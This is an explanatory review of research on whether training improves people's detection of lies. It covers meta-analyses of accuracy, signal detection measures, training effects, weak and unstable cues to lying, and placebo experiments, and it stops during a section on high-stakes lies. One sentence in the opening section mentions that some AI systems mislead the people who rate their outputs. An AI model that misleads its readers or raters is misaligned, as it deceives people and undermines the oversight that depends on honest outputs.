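# Does training people to detect deception work?

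## How is lie detection measured, and how well do untrained people do?

Deception detection means judging whether someone is lying or telling the truth. People mostly do it unaided, from what the person says and how they behave while speaking. Institutions also depend on this skill. When *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) reviewed the field, American courts barred both lie-detection technology and deception experts, and told jurors to weigh a witness's demeanour for themselves. Experiments going back at least to 1941 have mostly found that people are poor at detecting deception, which has prompted many attempts to train them, chiefly students and police officers. Whether such training works is now also a question for people who rate the outputs of AI systems, some of which mislead their readers.

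Whether training works depends a good deal on how researchers measure lie detection, because a person can catch more lies by trusting everyone less.

### The standard experiment

Nearly all the evidence comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers have people, called senders, make true or false statements about, for example, their opinions, an event in their lives, or a mock crime that only some of them committed. Other people, called judges, watch, hear or read the statements without knowing which are false, and either label each one a lie or a truth or rate its honesty on a scale. The researchers know the right answers because they arranged who would lie. Usually half the statements are lies, so a judge who guesses can expect to get 50% right.

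Bond and DePaulo gathered every English-language report of lie detection research they could find up to August 2005. They found 206 documents, covering 24,483 judges and 4,435 senders. In a typical study, 41 judges each saw 16 messages, one from each of 16 senders, and each message lasted 52 seconds. Most judges were college students watching strangers on video with sound. About 12% of the groups of judges had a special incentive to do well, and about 40% judged senders who had a particular reason to want to be believed.

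Bond and DePaulo's review is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of other studies. The analyst converts each result to a common measure and averages them, usually giving more weight to larger or more precise studies. The analyst also measures how much the results differ beyond what chance would produce. If they differ a lot, the average may not describe any actual situation well. If researchers tend not to publish disappointing results, the average of published results will be too high. Bond and DePaulo could check for this because 73 of their documents were unpublished. Accuracy was 53.75% in the unpublished work and 53.19% in the published work, so selective publication does not seem to have inflated the average.

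### Slightly better than a coin

Across 292 groups of judges who made lie-or-truth choices, the average score was 54% correct. Group scores ranged from 31% to 73%, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%. The extreme scores came from studies with few judgments, where chance has the largest effect, and studies with more judgments had scores closer to the overall average. After Bond and DePaulo allowed for chance differences between samples of judges, scores still varied between studies with a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points.

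The 54% figure combines different accuracy rates for truths and lies. In the 207 groups where truths and lies could be counted separately, judges correctly classified 61.34% of the truths but only 47.55% of the lies.

Some conditions improve accuracy slightly. Judges who saw silent video of the sender scored 50.5%, no better than guessing, while those who also had sound scored 54%. In controlled comparisons, judges did better with a written transcript than with silent video. Prior exposure to the sender raised accuracy from 52.3% to 55.9%. People whose jobs bring them into contact with liars did no better than others when both groups judged the same messages.

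Critics have long objected that laboratory lies are trivial and carry no stakes. Bond and DePaulo reply that researchers have by now studied murderers' lies, lies to lovers and lies in interrogations, and that accuracy stays within a few points of 50%. Their own reservation about the experiments seems harder to dismiss. Judges have to decide on the spot, from words and behaviour alone, but people asked how they discovered a real lie rarely mention the liar's behaviour at the time. They cite physical evidence or other people's accounts, which reached them days, weeks or months later. The 54% therefore measures how well people judge a stranger's statement on the spot, not how many lies eventually come to light.

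### Two quantities inside one score

Lie accuracy, the percentage of lies that judges catch, is not enough by itself to show whether training made them better at telling lies from truths. If a group catches 48% of lies before a course and 60% after it, the judges may have improved, or they may have become readier to say "lie" to everything, in which case they will also disbelieve more honest people.

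Signal detection theory measures people's ability to tell lies from truths separately from their general tendency to call statements lies. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) explains the method and lists lie detection among its uses. It also describes a similar problem with hypnosis, which sometimes helps people recall more but also makes them report more things that never happened. Researchers therefore have to ask whether hypnosis has improved people's memory or only made them more willing to report.

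In this theory, each statement leaves the judge with some impression of deceptiveness. Lies leave a somewhat stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so a nervous honest person can seem more deceptive than a fluent liar. The judge says "lie" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. Discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression that lies make and the average impression that truths make. Response bias, measured by the criterion c, is how far the threshold is from the midpoint between those averages.

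Nobody can observe the impressions, but two observable rates are enough to work both quantities out. The hit rate is the share of lies that the judge calls lies, which is the same thing as lie accuracy. The false-alarm rate is the share of truths that the judge wrongly calls lies, or one minus truth accuracy. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

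Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half the area lies left of the centre, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies left of a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is about −1.

A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell lies from truths, and higher values mean that the judge does so better. When lies are what the judge is trying to detect, a positive c means a leaning towards answering "truth" and a negative c a leaning towards "lie".

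Bond and DePaulo's averages give a hit rate of 0.4755 and a false-alarm rate of 1 − 0.6134, or 0.3866. The corresponding z values are about −0.061 and −0.288. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of about 0.23, and the negative of their mean gives a c of about 0.17. Bond and DePaulo calculated d′ separately for each of the 207 groups and found a mean of 0.24 and a median of 0.22.

This is a weak ability to detect lies, with a mild lean towards believing people. Two bell curves 0.23 standard deviations apart share about 91% of their area. If such a judge heard one lie and one truth and had to pick out the lie, the theory predicts they would be right about 56% of the time.

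The next table keeps that ability fixed and moves only the threshold. The second row is the real average; the formulas supply the others.

| Criterion c | Lean | Lies judged correctly | Truths judged correctly | Overall, if half are lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | Clearly towards "truth" | 35% | 73% | 54% |
| 0.17 | Mildly towards "truth" | 48% | 61% | 54% |
| 0 | None | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| −0.50 | Clearly towards "lie" | 73% | 35% | 54% |
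| −1.00 | Strongly towards "lie" | 87% | 19% | 53% |

A course that moved people from the second row to the fourth would raise their lie accuracy from 48% to 73% without making them any better at telling liars from honest people.

In studies where judges caught more of the lies, they tended to get fewer of the truths right (a correlation of −0.53), and Bond and DePaulo conclude that studies differ mainly in how suspicious their judges are. Judges called 57% of statements true in studies where senders had no special reason to be believed and 53% in studies where they had one, but accuracy hardly differed between the two sets of studies. However, experiments that varied motivation directly found that motivated senders' lies were slightly easier to tell from their truths, so motivation may affect more than how suspicious judges are.

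Overall accuracy is a safer figure than lie accuracy. It barely changes in the table, and its correlation with d′ across the 207 groups was 0.988. But this holds only for tests with equal numbers of lies and truths and for judges of weak ability. For a judge with a d′ of 2, far higher than is usual in this field, a shift in c from 0 to −1 would cut overall accuracy from 84% to 74% even though the judge's ability stayed the same. For this reason, Stanislaw and Todorov count the proportion of correct answers among the measures that mix ability with bias.

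d′ has weaknesses of its own. It is independent of bias only if the impressions from lies and from truths both follow bell curves of equal width, which a plain lie-or-truth test cannot check. Short tests cause a more practical difficulty. A judge who catches all eight lies in a set of sixteen statements has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite, and the researcher must then adjust the counts slightly to get a usable number.

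### Truth bias and the base rate

Researchers call a tendency to believe messages truth bias, and a tendency to disbelieve them lie bias. The communication researcher Levine measures truth bias as the share of all messages that a judge calls honest. This share has always been above half in his own studies, and it averaged about 57% in Bond and DePaulo's data. It may well be higher outside the laboratory, because experiments make people ask whether a statement is true when they would ordinarily just accept it. The measure is simple, but interpreting it requires knowing the true proportion of honest messages. If 90% of the messages were honest, a flawless judge would call 90% of them honest and have no bias. The criterion c does not have this problem.

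The base rate is the share of all judged statements that are lies. Experimenters nearly always set it at 50%, but lies are much rarer in most real settings. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data to examine the consequences of using a 50% base rate. The veracity effect is the higher accuracy for truths than for lies.

If judges with the average rates above assessed 1,000 statements, 100 of them lies, they would call about 48 of the lies and 348 of the 900 truths lies. Their overall accuracy would rise to 60% without any improvement in skill, because they are better at recognizing truths than lies and most of the statements are now true. Only 12% of their accusations would be correct, compared with about 56% in the laboratory, where half the statements were lies. A judge who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time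 but would detect none of the lies.

The calculation assumes that people are equally suspicious everywhere. Bond and DePaulo doubt this because people have some idea of where lies are common, and liars who can choose where to lie will go where others are most trusting.

### Effect sizes

Studies of training use different tests, so reviewers need a common unit for comparing gains. They usually use the effect size d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the spread) of individual scores. If untrained judges average 54%, trained judges average 58%, and individual scores in both groups have a standard deviation of 10 points, then d is 4 divided by 10, or 0.4. Many reviews report g, which is d corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

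Despite the similar symbol, d is a different measure from d′. The spread in d′ is how much a judge's impressions vary across statements, while the spread in d is usually how much scores vary between people.

A skill can have a fairly large effect size and still be of little use. Bond and DePaulo also calculated an effect size (d) for untrained people by comparing how honest truths and lies seemed to judges, and got about 0.4. That is larger than the typical effect in roughly 60% of the 474 lines of social-psychological research they used for comparison, but it reflects the same ability that gives 54% correct. Judges believed truths about 9 percentage points more often than lies, which is a fair fraction of the spread between judges but still leaves nearly half of all verdicts wrong. Judging how useful training is therefore requires converting its d back into lies caught and honest people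 disbelieved.

### What counts as training

Training here means anything that tries to improve people's own judgment before or while they judge. It may teach cues, the observable features of speech or behaviour that are supposed to give liars away. It may also give feedback, telling judges after each verdict whether they were right, or simply tell them what to pay attention to. A session can combine these methods.

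Polygraphs, brain scans and software that scores a text for signs of lying do not count, because a device makes part of the judgment. Written scoring systems are a borderline case. Bond and DePaulo treated formally checking a statement's content against a list of criteria as an aid and excluded it, but teaching people to notice the same features themselves is training.

They also left out all judges who had received experimental training or instructions on how to detect deception, so their averages are a baseline for people without either. A training study needs its own baseline, because some sets of lies are easier to detect than others. The usual design trains one group but not another and has both judge the same statements. Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, pooled 30 studies that compared trained judges with a control group in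 this way.

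## How much does training improve accuracy on average?

Three meta-analyses have pooled experiments that compared trained judges with untrained ones, and all three found that training raises accuracy. The largest meta-analysis implies a gain of about 4 percentage points, mostly from catching more lies. But results vary so much between studies that this average is a poor predictor of any one course's effect.

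### The first two meta-analyses

The communication researchers Frank and Feeley published the first of the three meta-analyses in 2003. It combined 20 comparisons of trained and untrained groups from 11 published studies and found an average effect of d = 0.41. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, gives the same result in percentages. Untrained judges averaged 54% accuracy, as they do in the wider literature, and trained judges averaged 58%.

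Frank and Feeley thought that this might understate what training can do, because most of the experiments used lies unlike the high-stakes ones that police or customs officers face. Matsumoto (2012) described the effect as modest, but noted that the training techniques had limitations and that only two of the 11 studies involved law enforcement officers. The communication researcher Docan-Morgan argued that the studies ignored basic principles of teaching: nobody assessed what the trainees needed, the content was thin, and both trainer and trainee were passive.

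In 2012 Driskell published a larger meta-analysis of 16 published studies, with 30 comparisons and 2,847 trainees. The average effect was d = 0.50.

Hauch and colleagues object that Frank and Feeley, like Driskell, treated comparisons that share an untrained group as separate experiments. Many training studies have several trained groups, each taking a different lesson, but only one untrained group. For example, a study with 40 untrained judges and three trained groups of 40 yields three comparisons, all of which depend on the same 40 untrained people. If those 40 happen to score 50% when untrained people would normally score 54%, every comparison overstates the benefit of training by 4 points, yet the analyst treats the three results as independent. The analyst also counts 240 people when only 160 took part, which makes the average look more precise than it is.

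But counting a control group repeatedly can either raise or lower the average. A control group that did unusually well would make training look worse each of the three times it was counted. Driskell knew of the problem and repeated the analysis with one combined result per study, which raised the average slightly, to 0.54. The high average is probably due more to the studies that Driskell left out.

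### Thirty controlled studies

Hauch and colleagues searched for published and unpublished studies and asked researchers in the field for more. They found 30 studies from 1981 to 2011 that had both a trained group and a control group, with 3,614 participants in total. The judges were students in about 86% of the studies and police or parole officers in about 10%. Each judge assessed 20 statements on average, mostly on video.

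When a study had several trained groups, the reviewers averaged its comparisons so that each study counted only once. They excluded groups that received deliberately useless lessons or false feedback. If a study's authors described a difference only as "nonsignificant", the reviewers entered it as zero.

The average effect on overall accuracy was g = 0.331, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.262 to 0.400. This is a small to medium effect, about a third smaller than Driskell's.

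Thirteen of the 30 studies were missing from Driskell's analysis. Hauch and colleagues averaged those 13 separately and got an effect of 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero. A plain average of 16 studies at 0.54 and 13 studies at 0.08 is 0.33, so the missing studies can account for the whole difference between the two reviews. Driskell used only published work, which can explain at most eight of the 13 omissions, because only eight of the 30 studies were unpublished.

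### What the average means in correct answers

Converting an effect of 0.331 standard deviations into percentage points requires the standard deviation of judges' scores. If people guess on 20 statements, with a 50% chance of being right on each, chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 20), or about 11.2 percentage points. If judges differ little in real skill, the standard deviation of their actual scores will be close to that, and the gain from training will be 0.331 × 11.2, or about 3.7 points.

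We can check this conversion against Frank and Feeley's results. Their gain of 4 points and d of 0.41 imply a standard deviation of about 10 points, close to what chance alone would produce.

A judge who scored 54% before training would therefore score about 58% after it. Levine puts the gain at 4 or 5 points and compares it to getting 12 answers out of 20 right instead of 11. He points out that trained judges are still only slightly better than chance, and that the gain shrinks when researchers compare trained judges with people who had placebo training instead of no training.

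The same real improvement can produce very different effect sizes because the spread depends on how many statements each judge assesses. The next table shows this for a gain of 4 points, assuming that chance is the only source of spread.

| Statements per judge | Standard deviation of scores | Effect size of a 4-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 0.25 |
| 20 | 11.2 points | 0.36 |
| 50 | 7.1 points | 0.57 |
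| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.80 |

By the usual labels for effect sizes, this improvement would be small on the shortest test and large on the longest. One course may have a larger effect size than another only because its test was longer, so percentages are a better way to compare courses when the researchers report them.

### Lies and truths separately

Only 11 of the 30 studies, with 1,274 judges, reported lie accuracy and truth accuracy separately. In those studies, Hauch and colleagues found that training raised lie accuracy by g = 0.422 (confidence interval 0.299 to 0.544). The effect on truth accuracy was 0.060, and its confidence interval, from −0.063 to 0.184, includes zero. Leaving out one study with an unusually large effect on lie accuracy reduced that average to 0.362.

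On a test with 10 lies and 10 truths, chance alone gives the scores for lies and for truths a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points each. With that spread, the average effects mean that trained judges catch about 7 more lies in every 100 and recognize about 1 more truth in every 100. The gain for lies is probably a little larger, because judges also differ in how readily they say "lie", which widens the real spread.

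Accuracy improved on lies but barely changed on truths, as one would expect if training made judges slightly better at telling lies from truths and also more suspicious. Greater suspicion alone cannot explain these averages, because it would have lowered accuracy on truths and left overall accuracy almost unchanged. If judges had only become better at telling the two apart, accuracy would have risen on both lies and truths.

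The older studies are less favourable. Levine reports that lie accuracy rose from 49% to 55% with training while truth accuracy fell from 58% to 56%, and says one could reasonably conclude that training merely makes judges more cynical. Signal detection measures calculated from these percentages suggest a slightly better result. Training removed nearly all of the judges' bias towards answering "truth" (the criterion c fell from 0.11 to 0.01), but it also slightly improved their ability to tell lies from truths (d′ rose from 0.18 to 0.28).

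How useful that is depends on how common lies are. If 100 of 1,000 statements were lies, at these rates trained judges would catch 55 of them instead of 49, but would wrongly disbelieve 396 honest statements instead of 378. They would disbelieve three more honest statements for each additional lie they caught.

The average for truth accuracy also combines conflicting results. Truth accuracy improved significantly in six of the 11 studies, declined significantly in three, and did not change significantly in two. The results differed partly because some courses taught signs of truthfulness, which raised truth accuracy, while others taught signs of lying, which did not. Hauch and colleagues could not test directly for changes in response bias because most studies did not report how often judges had said "lie" or "truth".

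### How much the results vary

The effect of training on overall accuracy also varied widely between studies, from −0.67 to +1.42. Training significantly improved accuracy in 17 of the 30 studies and significantly reduced it in two. In the other 11, accuracy fell in eight and rose in three, but not significantly.

Some of the variation between results is chance, since many of the studies were small. The I² statistic estimates the share that reflects real differences between studies. It was about 80% here, and reviewers usually call 75% large. Training in the Reid Technique, an interrogation method popular in the United States, produced one of the best results and also the worst. It raised accuracy by 1.26 in a study that used interviews with suspects in real theft cases, and lowered it by 0.67 in one that used interviews after a mock crime.

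The narrow confidence interval around the average can therefore mislead an organization choosing a course, which needs to know how much courses differ. Hauch and colleagues calculated the interval with a fixed-effects model, which assumes that every course has the same true effect and that results differ only because of sampling error. They add that a model without this assumption led to comparable conclusions about the average. If the 30 studies are treated as equal in size, the published figures give an estimated standard deviation of about 0.4 for the true effects, which is larger than the average effect. If these effects follow a bell curve, about one course in five would make its trainees less accurate.

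### Length, format and practice

Given this variation, Hauch and colleagues sorted the studies by several features of the training to see which ones successful courses share. Many studies did not fully describe their training, so the study counts in each comparison do not add up to 30.

| Feature of the course or test | Studies | Average effect on accuracy (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Lasted 5 to 20 minutes | 4 | −0.03 |
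| Lasted 21 to 60 minutes | 7 | 0.39 |
| Lasted 61 to 180 minutes | 3 | 0.49 |
| Written instructions only | 10 | 0.47 |
| Written instructions with a lecture or video | 11 | 0.44 |
| Lecture or video only | 7 | −0.07 |
| Practice examples | 11 | 0.34 |
| No practice examples | 16 | 0.35 |
| Trainer present | 19 | 0.36 |
| No trainer present | 10 | 0.27 |
| Judges knew the share of lies in advance | 5 | 0.45 |
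| Judges did not know it | 19 | 0.22 |

Courses of up to 20 minutes did not improve accuracy on average, and neither did lectures or videos without written material. Hauch and colleagues suggest that people learn more from a text because they can reread it at their own pace. Practice examples made no difference. The differences between courses with and without a trainer, and between small and large classes, were small enough to be due to chance.

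They advise giving trainees written instructions and making the course at least 60 minutes long. The advice on length is based on very little evidence. Only 14 studies reported how long the training took, and the three with training longer than an hour had 201 participants in total. The statistical test also overstates the certainty of the result, because it again assumes that courses within each group have the same true effect. If true effects vary as much as they seem to, a gap of 0.4 between an average of four studies and an average of seven could well be due to chance.

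All these comparisons are also hard to interpret because studies weren't randomly assigned to use long or short courses, or texts or lectures. Researchers who gave longer courses may also have taught different cues or used lies that were easier to detect, so an effect that appears to come from course length could come from one of those differences. Hauch and colleagues found that many of the features overlapped in this way, and that there were too few studies to separate their effects.

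Average training effects differed between laboratories about as much as they did between short and long courses. Studies by Zuckerman's group and by Sporer's group averaged about 0.57, eight studies by deTurck, Feeley, Levine and their collaborators averaged 0.29, and one set of three studies averaged −0.13. The laboratories also used different methods. For example, Sporer's group always taught signs of truthfulness, and Zuckerman's always used statements about liking people or things, so we cannot tell which of these differences matters.

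The training effect was larger when judges knew in advance what proportion of the statements were lies, perhaps because this kept them from favoring either answer. This would be hard to reproduce outside the laboratory, where people rarely know how many of the statements they hear are false.

The review also gives some evidence on Frank and Feeley's complaint about low stakes. The average effect was 0.35 when senders had no special motivation to be believed, 0.27 when they had a small or moderate incentive, and 0.51 when the reviewers judged their motivation to be high. The differences were not significant, and the high-motivation figure comes from four studies with 241 judges. Training may work better on serious lies, but there are too few studies to show it.

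### Unpublished studies

The 22 published studies had an average effect of 0.371, while the eight unpublished ones averaged 0.202. On a 20-statement test, these effects correspond to gains of about 4 points and about 2 points. The gap suggests selective publication, since researchers may not publish a study when the training fails to help.

Hauch and colleagues used a method called trim and fill to estimate how much missing studies had affected the average. The results of small studies should scatter about evenly above and below the true average. If there are too few poor results, the method estimates how many are missing, adds estimated results for them, and recalculates the average. This lowered the estimate only from 0.331 to 0.312.

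That correction may be too small. Four of the eight unpublished studies came from the laboratory of Sporer, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, and their average effect was 0.572. The weights and averages in the meta-analysis imply an effect of about 0.01 for the other four. Four studies with fewer than 500 participants cannot establish that training does nothing, but they do suggest that the published average is too high. The evidence is compatible with a true average gain closer to 2 points than 4.

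### Before-and-after studies

All the figures so far come from studies that tested each group once, after training. Other researchers test people before and after a course, and some have found much larger gains. Hauch and colleagues analyzed these before-and-after studies separately.

Two studies tested a trained group before and after, without a control group. Both used a computer program called Agent99 Trainer, and their average effect was 0.97. Six studies tested both a trained and an untrained group before and after, so the reviewers could subtract the untrained group's improvement from the trained group's. The average effect in these studies was only 0.20, ranging from −1.11 to +1.16. Part of the difference may be due to the program, since the two sets of studies did not teach the same things. But without a control group, the measured effect includes all improvement between the two tests,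 even if some of it comes from practice at the task or from an easier second set of statements.

People can improve between tests without training, and a study needs a control group to detect this. In *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, Stanley and Webster (2019) randomly assigned about 150 older adults to a lesson on facial cues, a lesson on verbal cues or a control condition. The control group was more accurate on the second test than on the first, while the group that studied facial cues became less accurate.

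The same caution applies to promising results from professionals. *Teaching professionals to detect deception* (2012) describes a two-and-a-half-hour workshop for 99 staff at a maximum-security forensic hospital in the United States. They judged written transcripts before and after it, and their accuracy rose from 61% to 70%, a gain more than twice the average in the controlled studies. The workshop may well have caused some of this gain, because it taught people to analyze what a speaker says, and this kind of training does best in controlled studies. But the two scores alone are not enough to tell how much the staff would have improved on a second test without the workshop. If untrained colleagues had gained 5 points, only 4 of the 9 points would be due to the workshop.

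### The age of the evidence

Hauch and colleagues last searched for studies in February 2011, so their average includes no experiments from the past fifteen years. No later meta-analysis of training for human judges appears to have replaced it. Their average also doesn't show how long the benefits last. They recommend testing trainees again after various delays, and giving professionals several sessions to help them retain what they learn.

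*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) combines results from 3,653 machine learning models that classify statements by their wording, and gives an average accuracy of 74.4%. This is far above the roughly 58% that people reach after training, but the tasks were often very different. About 42% of the reports the paper covers dealt with fake reviews, and only about 12% clearly stated how the researchers knew which statements were true.

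## Why does teaching the signs of lying help so little?

Most lie-detection courses teach cues to lying, yet trainees still get about four in ten verdicts wrong afterward. One possible reason is that people look for the wrong things, such as shifty eyes, and courses have not corrected this well enough. Another is that there are hardly any good cues, so even someone who learns a list of cues perfectly gains little. Better lessons should help a lot if the first explanation is right, but will change little if the second is.

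### How much lies and truths differ

*Cues to deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 cues differ between liars and truth-tellers. On average, liars were less forthcoming and more tense, and their stories were less compelling. But many of the cues had only a weak link to lying or no discernible link.

Levine lists the 26 cues from that review that at least ten studies had measured. Only eight differed significantly between lies and truths, and six of those eight effects varied significantly from study to study. The next table gives some of the 26. A positive d means that lies contain more of the behaviour. The last column is calculated from d, assuming that half the statements are lies, that the cue follows bell curves of equal width in lies and truths, and that a judge measures it perfectly and uses nothing else.

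| Cue | Studies | Effect size (d) | Correct verdicts from this cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | 24 | −0.30 | 56% |
| Sounding uncertain | 10 | +0.30 | 56% |
| Seeming nervous | 16 | +0.27 | 55% |
| Vocal tension | 10 | +0.26 | 55% |
| Vocal pitch | 21 | +0.21 | 54% |
| Fidgeting | 14 | +0.16 | 53% |
| Posture shifts | 29 | +0.05 | 51% |
| Length of answer | 49 | −0.03 | 51% |
| Eye contact | 32 | +0.01 | 50% |
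| Smiling | 27 | 0.00 | 50% |

These figures put a rough limit on how accurate a judge using a list of cues can be. If the five strongest cues in the table were independent, their combined effect would be the square root of the sum of their squared effects, or about 0.60. A judge who measured all five perfectly would be right about 62% of the time. The real limit is probably lower, because the cues overlap. Someone who seems nervous is likely to sound tense and uncertain too, so the second and third signs add little to the first. The 58% that trained judges reach is therefore not far below the best they could do with such a list.

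### Whether people use the wrong cues

Surveys seem to support the idea that people look for the wrong signs. When researchers asked people in 58 countries how they could tell that someone was lying, the most common answer in 51 of them was that liars avoid eye contact, a sign the table shows to be worthless. But people may not know what they base their judgments on. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, therefore examined which speakers people had disbelieved instead of relying on what people said about their methods.

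They gathered results on 153 groups of speakers and calculated how strongly each of 66 cues correlated with being judged a liar. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 a perfect one.) Eye contact mattered little. Its correlation was −0.15, while the typical cue's was about 0.25 in either direction. People were much more likely to disbelieve speakers who seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49), or whose stories were implausible (0.47).

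The cues that influence people's verdicts are more sensible than the ones people say they use. Hartwig and Bond compared how strongly 57 cues were related to actual lying and to being disbelieved, and the two relationships correlated at 0.59. In 25 groups of speakers for whom researchers had measured both at once, the correlation was 0.72. People did react far too strongly to behaviour, as the average cue was nearly three times as closely related to their verdicts as to the truth. But they overreacted to nearly all the cues by a similar factor. After Hartwig and Bond allowed for that factor, only one of the 57 cues, arm movements, differed significantly in its relation to verdicts and to lying.

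Debunking myths about lying achieves so little partly because trainees, though they sincerely believe the myths, hardly use them to judge whether someone is lying. For example, teaching trainees to ignore eye contact changes few of their judgments because they hardly relied on it before the course.

Hartwig and Bond then estimated how much each explanation contributes to poor accuracy. They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to describe how people judge something they cannot observe directly, as a doctor judges disease from symptoms. In this model, accuracy is the correlation between people's judgments and the truth, and it is the product of three other correlations:

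accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × matching

The predictability of lying is how well a statistical equation can tell from the measured cues who is lying. The predictability of judgments is how well a similar equation can tell from the same cues whom people will disbelieve. Matching is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations, and it is high if people give the cues roughly the relative weights that they deserve. Hartwig and Bond's estimates were:

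0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

People have little to gain from learning to use different cues, because the cues they use already closely match those that predict lying. Raising that match from 0.93 to a perfect 1 would increase accuracy only from 0.21 to 0.23. The bigger limit is that cues predict lying poorly. Across 249 studies of how people judge other things, cues predicted the right answer with an average correlation of 0.80. If cues predicted lying that well, people would reach an accuracy of 0.47 without changing how they judge.

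The matching figure is less certain than it looks because Hartwig and Bond could not measure it directly. They calculated it by dividing 0.21 by the product of the other two numbers, assuming that whatever the cues fail to explain about lying is unrelated to whatever they fail to explain about people's judgments. If the two are slightly related, as they usually are in other research on judgment, the matching figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. People would then have more to learn, but improving from 0.73 to perfect matching would still raise accuracy only to about 0.27. Weak cues are the main problem under either assumption, and Hartwig and Bond conclude that making liars behave more differently from truth-tellers would help more than telling people which cues are valid.

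### Why cues do not carry over

The cues often look much better than this in single experiments. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, analyzed 144 groups of speakers for whom researchers had tried to predict lying from two or more cues. The average correlation between predicted and actual lying was 0.52, and Hartwig and Bond estimate that equations combining such cues would classify about 68% of new statements correctly. One cue usually accounted for most of the predictive power. The strongest cue in each study had an average correlation of 0.43 with lying, equivalent to a d of about 0.95, which is more than three times that of any cue in the table above.

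Levine thinks the field's central puzzle is that nearly every study finds a good cue to lying, but no cue stays good when other researchers study it again. He attributes this largely to overfitting, which means fitting an equation so closely to one set of data that it captures chance patterns in that set.

Suppose researchers score 64 speakers on ten behaviours, numbers close to the average in Hartwig and Bond's review, and use a computer to find the weights that best separate the liars from the others. Suppose also that none of the behaviours is related to lying. Some will still be more common among the liars in this sample by chance, and the computer will give them weight. The expected square of the resulting correlation is 10 ÷ 63, or 0.16, so the correlation will be about 0.40. That is enough to classify about two-thirds of these 64 speakers correctly, but the same equation would do no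 better than chance on the next 64.

Hartwig and Bond allowed for this kind of luck. Their uncorrected correlation of 0.52 would correspond to about 73% correct, which they reduced to 68% using a standard formula for the expected loss of accuracy on new cases. But the formula is valid only if the new cases resemble the old ones, with similar people lying in similar circumstances. Hartwig and Bond did not test equations from some studies on the speakers in others, so the 68% does not measure how well a cue list would work with different people or in different circumstances.

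Learning a cue in one setting probably helps little in others, because the same cue can indicate lying in one setting and honesty in another. A liar who has to improvise may hesitate more than an honest person, but a liar who has rehearsed may hesitate less than an honest person who is trying to remember. If hesitation had an effect of +0.5 in half of all studies and −0.5 in the other half, it would be a useful cue in every study, but its average effect would be zero.

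The history of individual cues fits this account. A 1981 meta-analysis found a very large effect for vocal pitch, 2.26, but the 2003 review put it at 0.21 and a later one at 0.18. For hand movements, the 2003 review found an effect of zero across 29 studies, while a smaller 2007 review found a highly significant effect of 0.38 across five. Levine points out that the cues researchers have studied most tend to have the weakest average effects, and he calls this shrinkage with added evidence a decline effect.

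Selective publication could produce much of the decline by itself. In a small study, only a large difference between liars and truth-tellers reaches statistical significance, so if mainly significant results are published, the first estimates of a weak cue will be far too high and later ones will fall. *Lessons From Pinocchio*, a paper based on computer simulations, concludes that selective publication, small studies and small numbers of estimates may have greatly inflated many reported cue effects. Some of the modest figures in the table above may therefore still be too high.

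### The placebo experiments

In a series of experiments published in 2005, Levine and four colleagues compared people who had no training with people who learned cues that research supported and people who had placebo training.

In the first experiment, one group learned four cues that earlier studies had linked to lying, a placebo group learned four that earlier studies had found to be unrelated to it, and a third group received no training. Levine recounts that the placebo group did better than the untrained group, and the group that learned the "valid" cues did worst. When the researchers repeated the experiment, the placebo group's advantage disappeared, and learning the valid cues still did not improve accuracy.

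The researchers then measured the behavior of the two people in their recordings, each of whom told four truths and four lies. Three of the four supposedly valid cues differed significantly between the lies and the truths, but in the opposite direction from that reported in the literature. Trainees who applied the lesson carefully would have been wrong more often than those who ignored it.

The signs of lying were also small compared with ordinary variation in behaviour. Where lies differed from truths, the effects were between 0.20 and 0.35. The two speakers differed from each other on seven of the eight cues, by between 0.41 and 2.72. On four of the eight cues, a single speaker's behaviour also changed from one truth to the next, or from one lie to the next, by between 0.41 and 0.84, which is still more than lies differed from truths. Police instructors sometimes advise comparing a suspect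 with his or her own normal behaviour, which would deal with the differences between people but not with these changes within one person.

In the final experiment, the researchers built the lesson from cues they had found in these same recordings, which no real course could do. This time the training helped. The trained group judged 58% of statements correctly, compared with 50% for the untrained group. But the placebo group, which was taught useless cues, reached 56%, a gain of six points compared with eight for the real training. The researchers had suspected that any lesson might make people examine statements more critically.

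Sixteen statements by two people are too few to show how often cues reverse, and another pair of speakers might have behaved as the literature predicts. Still, any course risks teaching cues that the next speaker reverses, because an instructor cannot know in advance how that person will behave when lying. The experiments also show that when trained people do better than untrained people, the gain can have little to do with the cues they were taught, and most of the evidence on training comes from such comparisons.

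### High stakes and harder questions

The psychologist Paul Ekman and other researchers who favour cues argue that cues come from emotions such as fear of being caught, and that a student who lies about an opinion for a few dollars feels little of this emotion. If the liar has a lot to lose, the emotions should be stronger and harder to hide.

DePaulo and colleagues found some support for this in their 2003 review. Cues were more pronounced when people were motivated to succeed, and the effect was stronger when success mattered to their identity than when it brought money or another material reward.

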